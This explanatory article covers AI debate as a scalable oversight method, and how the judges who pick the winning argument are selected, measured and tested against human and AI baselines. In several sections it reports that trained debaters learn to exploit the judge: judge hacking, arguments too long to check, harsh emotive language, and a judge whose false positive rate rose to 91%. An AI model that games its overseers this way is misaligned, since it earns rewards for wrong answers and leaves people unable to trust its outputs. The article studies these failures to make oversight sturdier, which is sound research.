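# Judge competence in AI debate: how to select, train and test the humans or AI models who decide which argument wins

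## What the judge does in an AI debate and why the result depends on it

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisor cannot easily answer alone. Two AI systems argue against each other about an answer, and a judge reads the argument and decides which side wins. The judge may be a person, a group of people or another AI model. Debate is a form of scalable oversight, a group of methods that let a weaker overseer, in this case the judge, supervise more capable AI systems.

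Suppose a developer asks for a function that finds the median of a list of numbers. One AI system, the proposer, submits forty lines of code and claims they work on every list. A second system, the critic, objects that the function fails on lists of even length. Given 1, 2, 3 and 4, it returns 3 instead of 2.5. The proposer replies that some textbooks accept the upper of the two middle values. The critic points to the developer's request, which asked for the average of the two. The judge, who could not have audited forty lines of code, reads that one sentence of the request, runs the function on the four numbers, and rejects the answer. The critic receives a reward of 1 and the proposer 0, and a training algorithm adjusts both systems to produce the kind of statement that earned a reward more often.

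If the judge is instead in a hurry, skips the check and finds the remark about textbooks scholarly, the proposer gets the 1 and appeals to textbooks become more frequent. The training algorithm cannot distinguish this case from the previous one because it receives only the verdict.

### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate*. Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge picks the winner, perhaps instructed to choose "the agent who said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss. The three authors considered rewarding both agents for joint honesty but decided against it because, without an independent definition of honesty, the agents could agree on matching lies.

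Training works by self-play, in which copies of one model argue both sides, so each improvement on one side creates a harder opponent for the other. This follows the example of the board game Go, where a novice cannot evaluate a superhuman program's move but can watch two copies of the program finish the game and count the score. In debate, a person takes the place of the rules of Go and, unlike the rules, can pick the wrong winner. According to Quanta Magazine, language models were too weak in 2018 for anyone to try this in natural language, so "AI Safety via Debate" relied on conceptual arguments and a toy experiment.

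The best known of those arguments is an analogy with computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory problems require. It replaces the judge with an algorithm *H* that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If a single AI system supplies evidence *x* and *H* checks it, together they can solve the problems in the class NP. These are the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a fast algorithm can check, even if the proof is very hard to find. For example, a large sudoku may take a very long time to solve, but a filled-in grid is quick to check. In symbols, the answer is yes when ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*) = 1, where *q* is the question.

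If an opponent may reply with *y*, the condition becomes ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1, which means that some statement *x* must win against every reply. Each further turn adds another quantifier. When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with optimal play can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. One example is finding the winner of a turn-limited game of Go from a given position. Most complexity theorists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, but no one has proved it.

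Irving and his co-authors use prime numbers to show how debate lets a judge settle a large question by checking a small part of it. Suppose the question is how many primes are below 2²⁰, which is about a million. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong too, and Bob names that half. Alice then splits it, Bob names the wrong quarter, and after twenty splits they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to do some addition and subtraction and test whether that number is prime. If Alice's original total is right, Bob has no winning reply.

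*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how little of the debate such a judge has to read. In its example, a computation is laid out as a circuit of *s* logic gates. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob points to one he disputes. The judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes log₂(*s*) bits, and the values of that gate and its two inputs, which take one bit each. For a circuit of about a million gates, the total is 23 bits. The paper also proves that if an efficient debate can settle a question, it can do so with a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length.

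The theory in the 2018 paper makes the strong assumption that judges are "limited but free of error", and it gives the debaters unlimited computing power. It also lets the theorist choose the judge *H* to suit the problem, whereas a real judge already has habits. If *H* is faulty, optimal play still finds the value of the formula, but the formula contains the faulty *H*, and stronger debaters only find that value more reliably. Checking so little of the argument can make this worse, because when the verdict depends on a single check, a mistake in that check reverses the outcome even if the other million gates are sound.

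### Which parts of the central claim are about the judge

The proposal depends on the claim that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary between settings. The claim depends partly on the debaters, because a false answer must contain a flaw that the opponent can find and put into words within the allotted turns. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) found that dishonest debaters can often avoid being refuted by making arguments too long to check.

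A counterexample has no effect unless the judge recognizes it as one, a point that *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) makes about exposed flaws in general. The judge must also recognize when a flaw is invented, or else attacking a true claim works as well as attacking a false one. The judge also has to know how much a real flaw counts. In the 2018 game, one real flaw in an argument is enough to lose, even if the debater's other points were good. Competitive debating instead penalizes speakers who leave any of their opponent's arguments unanswered, and Irving and colleagues thought human judges might find the distinction unintuitive. Finally, a judge who already believes the false answer has to be willing to give it up, even when the refutation uses a premise that both debaters accept and the judge doubts.

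So the claim can be true for one judge and false for another, even with the same question and debaters. Irving and colleagues took the complexity result to imply that there is some threshold of judging performance above which only the debaters' abilities limit what debate can do. They did not know whether people are above that threshold, and human biases are the obvious reason to doubt it.

### Debate as training, and two kinds of error

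People can use debate to answer a single question by running it and acting on the verdict, but it was originally proposed as a way to train models. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) remark in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* that many AI safety readers have missed this. In training, the verdict is a reward, and the debaters change in response to it while the judge stays fixed. Afterwards, the model usually answers without any debate. A wrong verdict in a single debate leads to one wrong answer, but in training the harm depends on whether the error follows a pattern.

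If a judge reverses the right verdict at random 20% of the time, whatever the debaters write, a correct answer gets an average reward of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.2. With an error rate *e*, the averages are 1 − *e* and *e*, so correct answers keep an advantage of 1 − 2*e* as long as the judge is right more than half the time. Training needs more examples because of these errors, but it still moves toward correct answers. Judging each debate several times makes the reward less noisy. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) sampled their AI judge eight times per debate and gave the proposer the share of votes in its favor and the critic the rest, so six votes out of eight for the proposer gave rewards of 0.75 and 0.25. With a 20% random error rate, averaging eight independent votes reduces the standard deviation of the reward from 0.4 to about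 0.14.

A systematic error is a mistake that the judge makes predictably on a kind of question or argument. For example, a judge might accept every wrong answer that cites a textbook, even after the critic objects, and make no other mistakes. If one wrong answer in fifty cites a textbook when training begins, the judge's false positive rate, the share of wrong answers accepted, is only 2%. But on problems the proposer cannot solve, it can earn a reward only by citing a textbook, so training makes the citation more common. Once every wrong answer includes one, the false positive rate is 100%, even though the judge has not changed. Taking eight votes from this judge instead of one would not help, because it would accept the wrong answer every time.

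*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) makes the same point in terms of the distribution of questions. Enough sampling can overcome noise in human answers, but avoiding a systematic error requires asking different questions. A judge may be wrong on only a small fraction of the questions people normally receive, but trained debaters may steer toward strange questions that mostly fall within that fraction. The judge's accuracy measured before the debaters are trained therefore does not carry over to the debates it will see later.

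In a 2018 toy experiment by Irving and colleagues, the judge was a neural network that had to identify a handwritten digit from six visible pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. Accuracy rose to 88.9% when two debaters took turns revealing the pixels, one honest and one committed to a false label, both choosing their moves by a search that consulted the judge itself. This search also let the dishonest debater look for the judge's errors. The judge's mistakes on random pixels had been spread fairly widely over the digits, but the lies that still won in debate clustered on 8 and 9, such as a 5 passed off as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspected that the rules caused this clustering. Debaters could reveal only inked pixels, so an honest debater could not point to the blank spot where an 8 would have had a stroke.

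Exploiting a judge's errors to win a debate is now called judge hacking (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*). Both the proposer and the critic can do it, since the critic gains when the judge rejects a correct answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) observe in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that accepting a wrong answer teaches the proposer that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward it had earned.

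### Protocols and gaps

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer without an opponent. In many versions, the judge may question the consultant. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) assigned the consultant the correct answer half the time. Assigning answers this way makes consultancy a somewhat easy baseline to beat, because half of the consultants have to argue for something false. In open consultancy (Roger, 2024, *Open consultancy*), the AI system chooses which answer to defend. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found that AI judges in open consultancy were about equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right or wrong answer, so training on their verdicts could amplify the consultant's mistakes. The paper also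 tested open debate, in which one debater chooses an answer and the other must oppose it. There the judges caught many more of the wrong choices but also doubted somewhat more of the right ones.

Many recent debates have a proposer, who offers an answer, and a critic, who assesses or attacks it. Experiments differ in whether the critic is free to agree with the proposer, and a judge needs to know which rule applies. In the study by Elasky and colleagues, the critic could agree, so its disagreement was some evidence that the answer was wrong. In the experiments by Wells and colleagues, the critic earned a reward only when the judge rejected the proposal. That critic could be expected to object to right and wrong answers alike, so the judge could learn only from the content of its objections.

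The judge can be weaker than the debaters in two ways. With an information gap, the debaters can see evidence that the judge cannot. Researchers usually create this gap with a reading test in which only the debaters have the text. Irving and colleagues suggested this kind of substitute for more capable debaters in 2018, when no AI system reasoned better than people on most tasks. With a capability gap, everyone sees the same evidence, but the debaters reason about it better. In one pairing that Elasky and colleagues tested on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual grid puzzles, the debater solved 62.5% of the puzzles alone and the judge solved 12.5%.

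These gaps place different demands on a judge. When the text is hidden, the judge mostly weighs quotations. In the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, a software tool confirmed that these were genuine. Under a capability gap, the judge has to check reasoning it could not have produced. In the same experiments, judges who could not see the article answered better with debate than without help, but results were mixed when nothing was hidden. Success with a hidden text is therefore weak evidence that a judge can oversee a system that reasons better than the judge does, which is the ultimate purpose of debate.

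### The abilities a judge needs

To follow the argument, a judge has to keep track of what is in dispute, which statement answers which, and what a concession implies. This does not always require expertise. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, where the dispute narrows to one inference. A judge who understands none of the terms may still see that the conclusion follows from premises both sides accept. They are less sure about a debate of a hundred statements where the judge can hold only three in mind at once.

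Checking a claim is a separate ability, or at least a separate habit. A judge could describe the dispute over the median perfectly and never run the function. Elasky and colleagues saw this in AI judges. In the two of their five model pairings where debate didn't help, the judges' rate of independent checking fell by tens of percentage points once a critic joined, and the judges treated the critic's disagreement as testimony to summarize.

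The judge must also resist the influence of style, including length, fluency, confidence and indignation. A confident tone is some evidence of knowledge in ordinary life, but it stops being evidence once training rewards the tone itself. The critics that Wells and colleagues trained learned to sway a weak judge with harsh, emotive language.

Finally, a judge has to recognize when it doesn't know the answer. Irving and colleagues considered honest ignorance acceptable and successful lies potentially disastrous, and they wanted judges to reward a debater who admits that a question is too hard, provided the debater can defend that admission against the opponent. The judge's own uncertainty also matters. Carro and colleagues asked their judges to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 before and after the debate, which makes it possible to check calibration, or how closely a judge's confidence matches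 how often it is right. If a judge can't tell who is right during training and splits the reward evenly whatever the debaters write, the debaters learn nothing. If it instead guesses with high confidence, and its guesses favor one style of argument, the debaters learn to use that style.

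## How to measure whether a judge is competent

A researcher can test a judge by running debates about questions whose answers the researcher knows and the judge does not. Counting the correct verdicts is easy, but it is harder to choose a measure on which a lazy judge scores badly and to work out how the judge would have done without the debate.

### Running the test

If the judge can recall an answer or look it up, the test measures memory. Carro and colleagues therefore wrote their own questions about ten scientific and technological developments that few members of the public know about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules). An AI judge's training data may also include the questions. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran debates about science-fiction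 stories that the judge could not read. To check whether the questions had leaked into the training data, they also asked AI judges the same questions without the story or a debate. The judges chose the correct answer from two options 48% of the time, no better than guessing.

The answer key must also be correct. Elasky and colleagues found that most of the benchmarks they surveyed were either too easy for current models or had noisy labels. In one coding benchmark, the debates revealed tasks whose automatic tests did not match the written specification, so a careful judge can be marked wrong on those tasks.

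Before the debate, the judge picks an answer and states a confidence. Carro and colleagues did this in the same session as the debate, so they didn't need a separate group of judges who saw no debate. They also had about half of their judges start with a false belief about the topic, so that they could count separately the people debate corrected and the people it misled, who can cancel out in an average. Their human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, but such gains have to be read against the starting level, since tossing a coin would have raised the same judges' accuracy to 50%.

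Researchers control for anything unrelated to the truth that might sway the judge. Khan and colleagues capped every transcript at 900 words, whether it had one speaker or two, and showed each debate to the AI judges twice, reversing the order of the debaters the second time. Carro and colleagues gave each person only one debate, so that no debate could affect the verdict on another.

Afterwards the judge gives a verdict and a new confidence. Some AI judges reply with something other than "correct" or "incorrect", and the researcher should decide in advance how to count these replies. If the researcher excludes them, failing to answer hard questions can raise a judge's score. *SLMJury* (2026), a test of 16 small language models as judges, reports the share of usable replies separately from accuracy.

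It also helps to ask judges for their reasons, because a judge can reject a wrong answer without having found the error. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains worked solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban, with experts' notes on the errors. One part contains arguments that correctly call a program faulty but name the wrong fault. A judge who endorses such an argument reaches the right verdict about the program but accepts a false explanation.

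### The two error rates and the gap between acceptance and truth

Let *a* be the share of answers that are correct. The judge accepts a share TPR of the correct answers (the true positive rate) and a share FPR of the wrong ones (the false positive rate). The share of correct answers it rejects is the false negative rate, FNR = 1 − TPR. The share of all answers that the judge accepts is then

*p* = *a*·(1 − FNR) + (1 − *a*)·FPR.

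Subtracting *a* from both sides gives the gap between how often the judge approves and how often it should:

gap = *p* − *a* = (1 − *a*)·FPR − *a*·FNR.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, uses this formula to track judges during training. Suppose a proposer gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 are correct, and the judge has a false positive rate of 0.9 and a true positive rate of 0.97. The judge accepts 194 of the 200 correct answers and 720 of the 800 wrong ones, or 914 in total. The proposer therefore appears to be right 91% of the time, although it is right only 20% of the time. The gap between the two rates is 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.714.

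These figures are close to those from a real experiment. Zhou trained a small model on its own verdicts about grade-school math problems, and by the end the model accepted 94% of its answers, though only 20% were correct.

A stricter judge with the same true positive rate and a false positive rate of 0.01 would accept 194 correct answers and 8 wrong ones, for a gap of 0.002. Zhou obtained roughly these rates from the same model by having it solve each problem without seeing the proposed answer, then accept only answers that matched its own.

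A bad judge can have a small gap, because the two terms can cancel. A judge that accepts 200 of the 1,000 answers at random will accept about 40 correct ones and 160 wrong ones, and its gap is zero. The gap also cannot exceed 1 − *a*, since FPR is at most 1. If the proposer is right 90% of the time, even a judge that accepts everything has a gap of only 0.1, so a small gap on easy questions does not rule out a lenient judge.

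For debate training, the most direct summary is TPR − FPR, which statisticians call Youden's J. It is how much more reward a correct answer gets than a wrong one, on average, and it equals 1 − 2*e* when both kinds of error occur at the same rate *e*. It is 0.07 for the lenient judge above and 0.96 for the strict one.

### Putting the result in one number

This table scores both judges, and two that ignore the answers completely, on the same 1,000 answers.

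| Judge | Accepts | Gap | Accuracy | TPR − FPR | Macro-F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 914 | 0.71 | 27.4% | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Strict | 202 | 0.00 | 98.6% | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Accepts 20% at random | 200 | 0.00 | 68.0% | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | −0.20 | 80.0% | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.00 |

A judge can score well on accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, by favoring whichever verdict is most often correct. Rejecting everything scores 80% here because 80% of the answers are wrong. If 90% of the answers were correct, the lenient judge would score 88.3% instead of 27.4%. In an experiment in *VeRA* (2026), a paper about generating reasoning problems, 58 of 195 candidate answers were correct. A single AI judge had an accuracy of 72.8% in its first run, only 2.5 percentage points more than the 70.3% it would have scored by rejecting everything.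 It accepted 25 of the 137 wrong answers and rejected 28 of the 58 correct ones.

Macro-F1 is the average of two scores, one for accepting correct answers and one for rejecting wrong answers. The scores are 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN) and 2TN/(2TN + FP + FN), where TP is the number of correct answers accepted, TN is wrong answers rejected, FP is wrong answers accepted, and FN is correct answers rejected. Elasky and colleagues chose macro-F1 over accuracy because consultancy makes judges agree with the proposer more often, and accuracy would reward a judge that defaults to one verdict.

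But macro-F1 still depends on the mix of answers. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges on 1,000 responses, 83 of which broke a policy. Judge A caught 63 violations and wrongly flagged 133 harmless responses, while judge B caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69. Accuracy and macro-F1 both favor B. Balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on violations and its accuracy on harmless responses, favors A by 0.81 to 0.75. It ranks judges in the same order as TPR − FPR and does not change with the mix. Collot and colleagues recommend it for that reason, but it gives the two error rates equal weight. Someone who considers rewarding a wrong answer much worse than failing to reward a right one still needs to see both rates.

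The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, is the correlation between the verdicts and the truth:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for a perfect judge, −1 for one that is always wrong, and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the correct answers. For a judge that rejects everything, the formula gives 0/0, which by convention counts as 0. Kenton and colleagues used MCC in their 2026 debate training because it uses all four counts (true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives) and falls when either the proposer or the critic exploits the judge. They defined reward hacking as a decline in the judge's MCC during training.

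MCC is less sensitive than accuracy to the mix of correct and incorrect answers, but it still depends on it. A judge with a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1 has an MCC of 0.80 when half the answers are correct and 0.50 when only 5% are. A fall in MCC can therefore come from a change in the proposer rather than in the judge, and the judge's two error rates will show whether it did.

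### Measuring confidence

If the judge gives each answer a score, the AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. It does not depend on the score the judge requires to accept an answer. Suppose a judge gives every correct answer 90 and every wrong answer 60, and accepts anything above 50. The AUC is 1, the highest possible, but the judge accepts every wrong answer.

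AUC can also measure whether confidence separates the judge's right verdicts from its wrong ones. *VERA* (2026), a paper on AI judges unrelated to the similarly named *VeRA*, reports this separately from the quality of the verdicts. A judge that is right 95% of the time may be just as confident in its wrong verdicts as in its right ones, so it can score lower on this measure than a judge that is right only 60% of the time.

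The Brier score is the average of (*q* − *o*)², where *q* is the probability the judge gave to an answer and *o* is 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if it was not. Lower is better. Giving 90% to an answer scores 0.01 if it is correct and 0.81 if it is wrong, so confident mistakes raise the average sharply. A judge that always answers 50% scores 0.25. If half the answers are correct, that judge is perfectly calibrated but does nothing to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Some papers add up the squared errors for both answers, which doubles the score, so comparing two papers' scores requires checking which definition each uses.

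The Brier score mixes calibration with the ability to tell right from wrong, so it can get worse while accuracy improves. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, had people consult an AI system about hard questions. Those who first read arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, but the difference was not significant. The first group's Brier score was significantly worse, at 0.376 compared with 0.329.

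A simpler check is to discard the verdicts the judge was unsure about. When Khan and colleagues dropped human verdicts with confidence below 75%, they kept 65% of the questions, and the judges were 94% accurate on those.

### What to compare the judge with

The lowest baseline is the judge's accuracy without a debate. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, people who had only the question and two answers were right 60% of the time, and those who read a debate were right 88% of the time. Beating this baseline shows that the debate contained something useful to the judge. When a proposer has written a whole solution, the nearest equivalent is to show the judge that solution without any arguments. Asking the judge to solve the problem from scratch would instead measure how hard the problem is for the judge.

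Consultancy tests how well a judge copes with one persuasive speaker. Human judges scored 78% in consultancy and AI judges scored 54%, while AI judges scored 76% in debate. Since the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, a judge who believes everything scores 50%. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the AI judge in one earlier study believed the consultant about 90% of the time. A debate score higher than that judge's consultancy score is therefore only weak evidence that debate works.

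In open consultancy, the AI system argues for the answer it prefers, so a judge who believes everything it says is as accurate as the system. If judges are more accurate in debate than in open consultancy, the opponent is helping them catch mistakes the system would really make. Open consultancy requires training the system to argue as convincingly as possible, but most experiments skip that step. Recchia and colleagues found in 2025 that even without this training, open consultancy is hard to beat reliably.

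A judge adds something only if the final verdicts are better than the advice that went into them. Judges can therefore be compared with plain deference, which means accepting the AI system's answer every time. Recchia and colleagues gave each of 192 people four questions, and the AI system's own answer was right on exactly three of them. People were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after talking to the system, but they would have scored 75% by copying its answers. The same comparison applies to a critic, whose own assessment may be better than the judge's. Elasky and colleagues use the difference between the two to predict when debate will help.

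All of these comparisons are fair only if both methods had the same resources. In the *VeRA* experiment, debate cut the average number of wrong answers accepted from 24.7 to 3.0 per run, but it used up to 25 model calls per answer, while the single judge used one. In *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, debate was barely better than combining the verdicts of a judge that looked at many random parts of an image. Elasky and colleagues added a second consultant in two of their code pairings to control for extra computation. In the one pairing where debate had helped, this did not close the gap. The judge's prompt mattered more there, since a simpler one improved the consultancy baseline and shrank debate's lead from 14 points of macro-F1 to 7.3.

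### Why hidden evidence inflates the result

Khan and colleagues' AI judge scored 92.5% when it could read the story and 48% when it couldn't. The judge lacked the text, so anything that passes on the relevant passages will raise its score, even if it adds no argument. Khan and colleagues note that without their tool for verifying quotations, the debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story.

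Such a gain is therefore no evidence that the judge has become better at checking arguments. Testing for that requires showing the judge everything the debaters see, as Elasky and colleagues did in their experiments. Even then, a judge can improve just by trusting a more capable critic, so they also counted how often the judges did their own checking. When the text is hidden from the judge, a useful control would be to show the judge the debaters' quotations without their arguments.

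### Sandwiching

In a sandwiching experiment, the AI system sits between two groups of people. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes three roles: non-experts who cannot do the task or supervise the system without help, a system that can do the task but may not do what the non-experts want, and experts who can reliably evaluate the result. The non-experts supervise the system using the method under test, and the researcher measures how far they fall short of what the experts achieve.

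One way to report this is the share of the gap between unassisted and expert performance that assistance closes, (assisted − unassisted)/(expert − unassisted). If the judge with the full story counts as the expert, debate closed a little over 60% of the gap for the AI judges of Khan and colleagues. Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching in 2021, and Samuel Bowman and colleagues tried it a year later with people who could chat with a language model. People using the model did better than either people or the model alone, although a later reanalysis suggests that many of them answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

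Sandwiching can test judges on questions that have no answer key, such as whether a medical explanation is sound, as long as experts agree on the answer. But the experts' mistakes also make the scores less accurate. If the system is right and the experts are wrong, a non-expert who sides with the system loses points.

### Does accuracy hold as the debaters improve?

A judge that does well against today's debaters may do badly against better ones, so a test should vary the debaters' skill. Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters from four language models. Some wrote several drafts of each argument and used the one that a model standing in for the judge rated most persuasive. The debaters were rated on the Elo scale used in chess, where a debater rated *E*₁ is expected to beat one rated *E*₂ with probability 1/(1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)). A debater with a 400-point lead is therefore expected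 to win about 91% of the time.

The judge's accuracy rose as the debaters became more persuasive, because they improved more at arguing for correct answers than for wrong ones. With consultants, accuracy fell as they became more persuasive. That might have been partly because the judge was gullible, so a follow-up, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), trained a better calibrated judge and also trained the debaters to win. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points after debate training. Both studies hid the text from the judge, so they do not show whether accuracy would rise when debaters simply reason better.

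Win rates can be computed without an answer key, but they come from the judge's own verdicts, so they rise with judge hacking as well as with real progress. Detecting the hacking requires questions with known answers. When the debates serve as training, *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* argues for measuring the trained proposer's accuracy, since the judge's accuracy is only a means to that.

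### Testing where nobody knows the truth

Every measure described so far except the win rate needs someone who knows the answers, and a judge is most useful where nobody does. To imitate that situation, Kenton and colleagues kept the correct answers out of training and used them only for auditing. The audit showed when their baseline began to exploit the judge. They point out that without it, developers could not tell when the exploitation began or which version of the model to keep.

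A judge's error rates can change during training, so measuring them once and correcting for them later is unreliable. The formula for *p* can be rearranged to estimate true accuracy from the acceptance rate, as *a* = (*p* − FPR)/(TPR − FPR). Before training, Zhou's judge accepted about 96% of correct answers and 65% of wrong ones. With these rates, the later acceptance rate of 94% implies that the model was more than 90% accurate. Its true accuracy was still 20%, and the estimate was wrong because training had raised the judge's false positive rate to 91%.

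*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) estimates an AI system's performance using experts who cannot name the right answer but can rule out a wrong one. A cardiologist, for instance, may not know what a patient has but be sure that it isn't heart disease. Suppose each question has four options and the experts are equally likely to rule out any of the three wrong ones. On average, they will rule out a third of the system's wrong answers, so if they rule out 10% of all its answers, about 30% are wrong. The same calculation can estimate how often a judge picks a wrong answer.

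A developer can mix questions with known answers into the training debates, hide the answers from the judge and the debaters, and track the judge's error rate on those questions. This catches a judge that is getting worse on all questions, but it misses debaters who exploit the judge only on questions without known answers. Those questions may be harder to check, since questions usually have answer keys because somebody found them easy to check.

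## How well people judge debates

Two experiments with human judges in 2022 found no benefit from debate. Later experiments found gains of 7 to 28 percentage points. The results differ mainly because the experiments let judges see different material and compared debate with different alternatives. The debaters' skill and the judges' earlier beliefs also matter.

Four of the experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, most of them science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For each question, the researchers kept the correct answer and one tempting wrong answer, and the judge had to choose between them.

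### Short debates with the story at hand

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 freelance writers to argue for answers to questions about stories. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three short quotations from the story. The judges were 194 crowdworkers who had 90 seconds to look through the story and choose an answer. In some rounds they saw only the story, in others the story and the quotations, and in others the story, the quotations and both arguments.

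The workers were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the story and quotations. Adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further. In a follow-up survey, workers who said they had read the quotations were more accurate than those who had not, but reading the arguments made no significant difference. A quarter of the workers said they mistrusted the arguments.

The writers had worked independently, so neither argument answered the other, and the researchers suspected that judges needed to see rebuttals. Their second experiment, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added rebuttals. This time they kept the best 16 of 32 judges from a pilot, gave them five minutes per judgment, and let them abstain. At first the scoring rewarded judges for answering if they were at least 60% sure, and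 the threshold later rose to 75%.

Under the first rule, judges with the story and quotations were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5% of the time. Judges who also read the arguments and rebuttals were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. Under the stricter rule, judges without the arguments and rebuttals were right 66.7% of the time and wrong 13.7%, while judges with them were right 64.7% of the time and wrong 13.3%. None of these differences was statistically significant.

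Two people rated a sample of the arguments from 1 to 10. The average was above 7, and arguments for correct answers scored higher than those for wrong ones, so bad writing doesn't explain the result. The arguments may instead have contained little that the judges couldn't find themselves, because the judges already had the best quotations and five minutes with the story.

### Judges who could not see the story

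In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, researchers at New York University withheld the story from the judges. Nineteen people, twelve of them from the university's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. In each round, a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of verified quotations. The judge could ask questions, estimated the probability that each answer was correct, and decided whether to continue the debate.

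The judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a difference that was just significant (*p* = 0.04). Debates were shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds to the consultancies' 4.0. The researchers estimated that judges could reach at most about 92.5% accuracy, because some questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct.

The comparison looks worse for consultancy once the judges' confidence counts. Each judge received a score of

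log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the final probability given to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who answers 50% and stops at once scores −1. The average was −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, so the typical consultancy judge would have scored better by ignoring the consultant. The penalty for length accounts for most of that shortfall. But even without it the judges learned very little from consultants, about 0.01 bits per round compared with 0.09 in debate.

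A judge can be right 74% of the time and still gain almost no information, because logarithmic scoring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Moving from 50% to 95% confidence in the correct answer gains log₂(0.95/0.5) = 0.93 bits, while moving to 95% on the wrong answer loses 3.32 bits. A judge who always finished at 95% would have to be right 78% of the time to avoid a net loss. Debate judges were also overconfident, though less severely, and were right 88% of the time when they were at least 95% confident.

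The same researchers also tried GPT-4 as the debater and found no benefit from debate. Judges were right 78% of the time in debate and 80% in consultancy. GPT-4 supplied less than half as much quoted text per round as the human debaters, and 35% of the text it quoted in debates was repeated. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer and only 74% when it argued for the right one. When human consultants argued for the wrong answer, judges were right 60% of the time.

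A few months later, Khan and colleagues did find that debate helped when the debaters were AI models. Their GPT-4-Turbo debaters used the most persuasive of sixteen drafts of each argument. The 88% accuracy in debate and 78% in consultancy reported earlier come from 953 verdicts by 21 judges on 47 questions. In the preceding weeks, the researchers had tried other prompts, models and word limits on different questions. Accuracy in debates with fixed transcripts stayed between 86% and 92% throughout, and judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy in every comparison.

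Letting judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy. That surprised the researchers, who had expected judges to steer the debate toward whatever they were unsure about. Of the 16 judges who answered a survey, 75% found debates easier to judge than consultancies, and 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations.

### Why the judges chose wrong answers

Both teams read the transcripts of the sessions that ended in a wrong verdict and labeled the causes. A session could have several causes, so the columns below do not add up to 100%.

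| Cause, as a share of wrong verdicts | Debate, human debaters (2023) | Consultancy, human consultants (2023) | Debate, GPT-4-Turbo (2024) | Consultancy, GPT-4-Turbo (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The honest side used the evidence poorly | 46% | 20% | 67% | 13% |
| The judge overlooked a clear argument or key evidence | 38% | 20% | 25% | 11% |
| A false intuition misled the judge | 29% | 24% | 5% | 3% |
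| The judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% | – | – |
| The honest debater did not answer the opponent | 21% | – | 26% | – |
| The judge could not get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | – | 52% | – | 74% |

The 2023 figures come from about two dozen wrong verdicts in each format, so one session changes a percentage by about four points. The 2024 figures come from 161 wrong verdicts in total.

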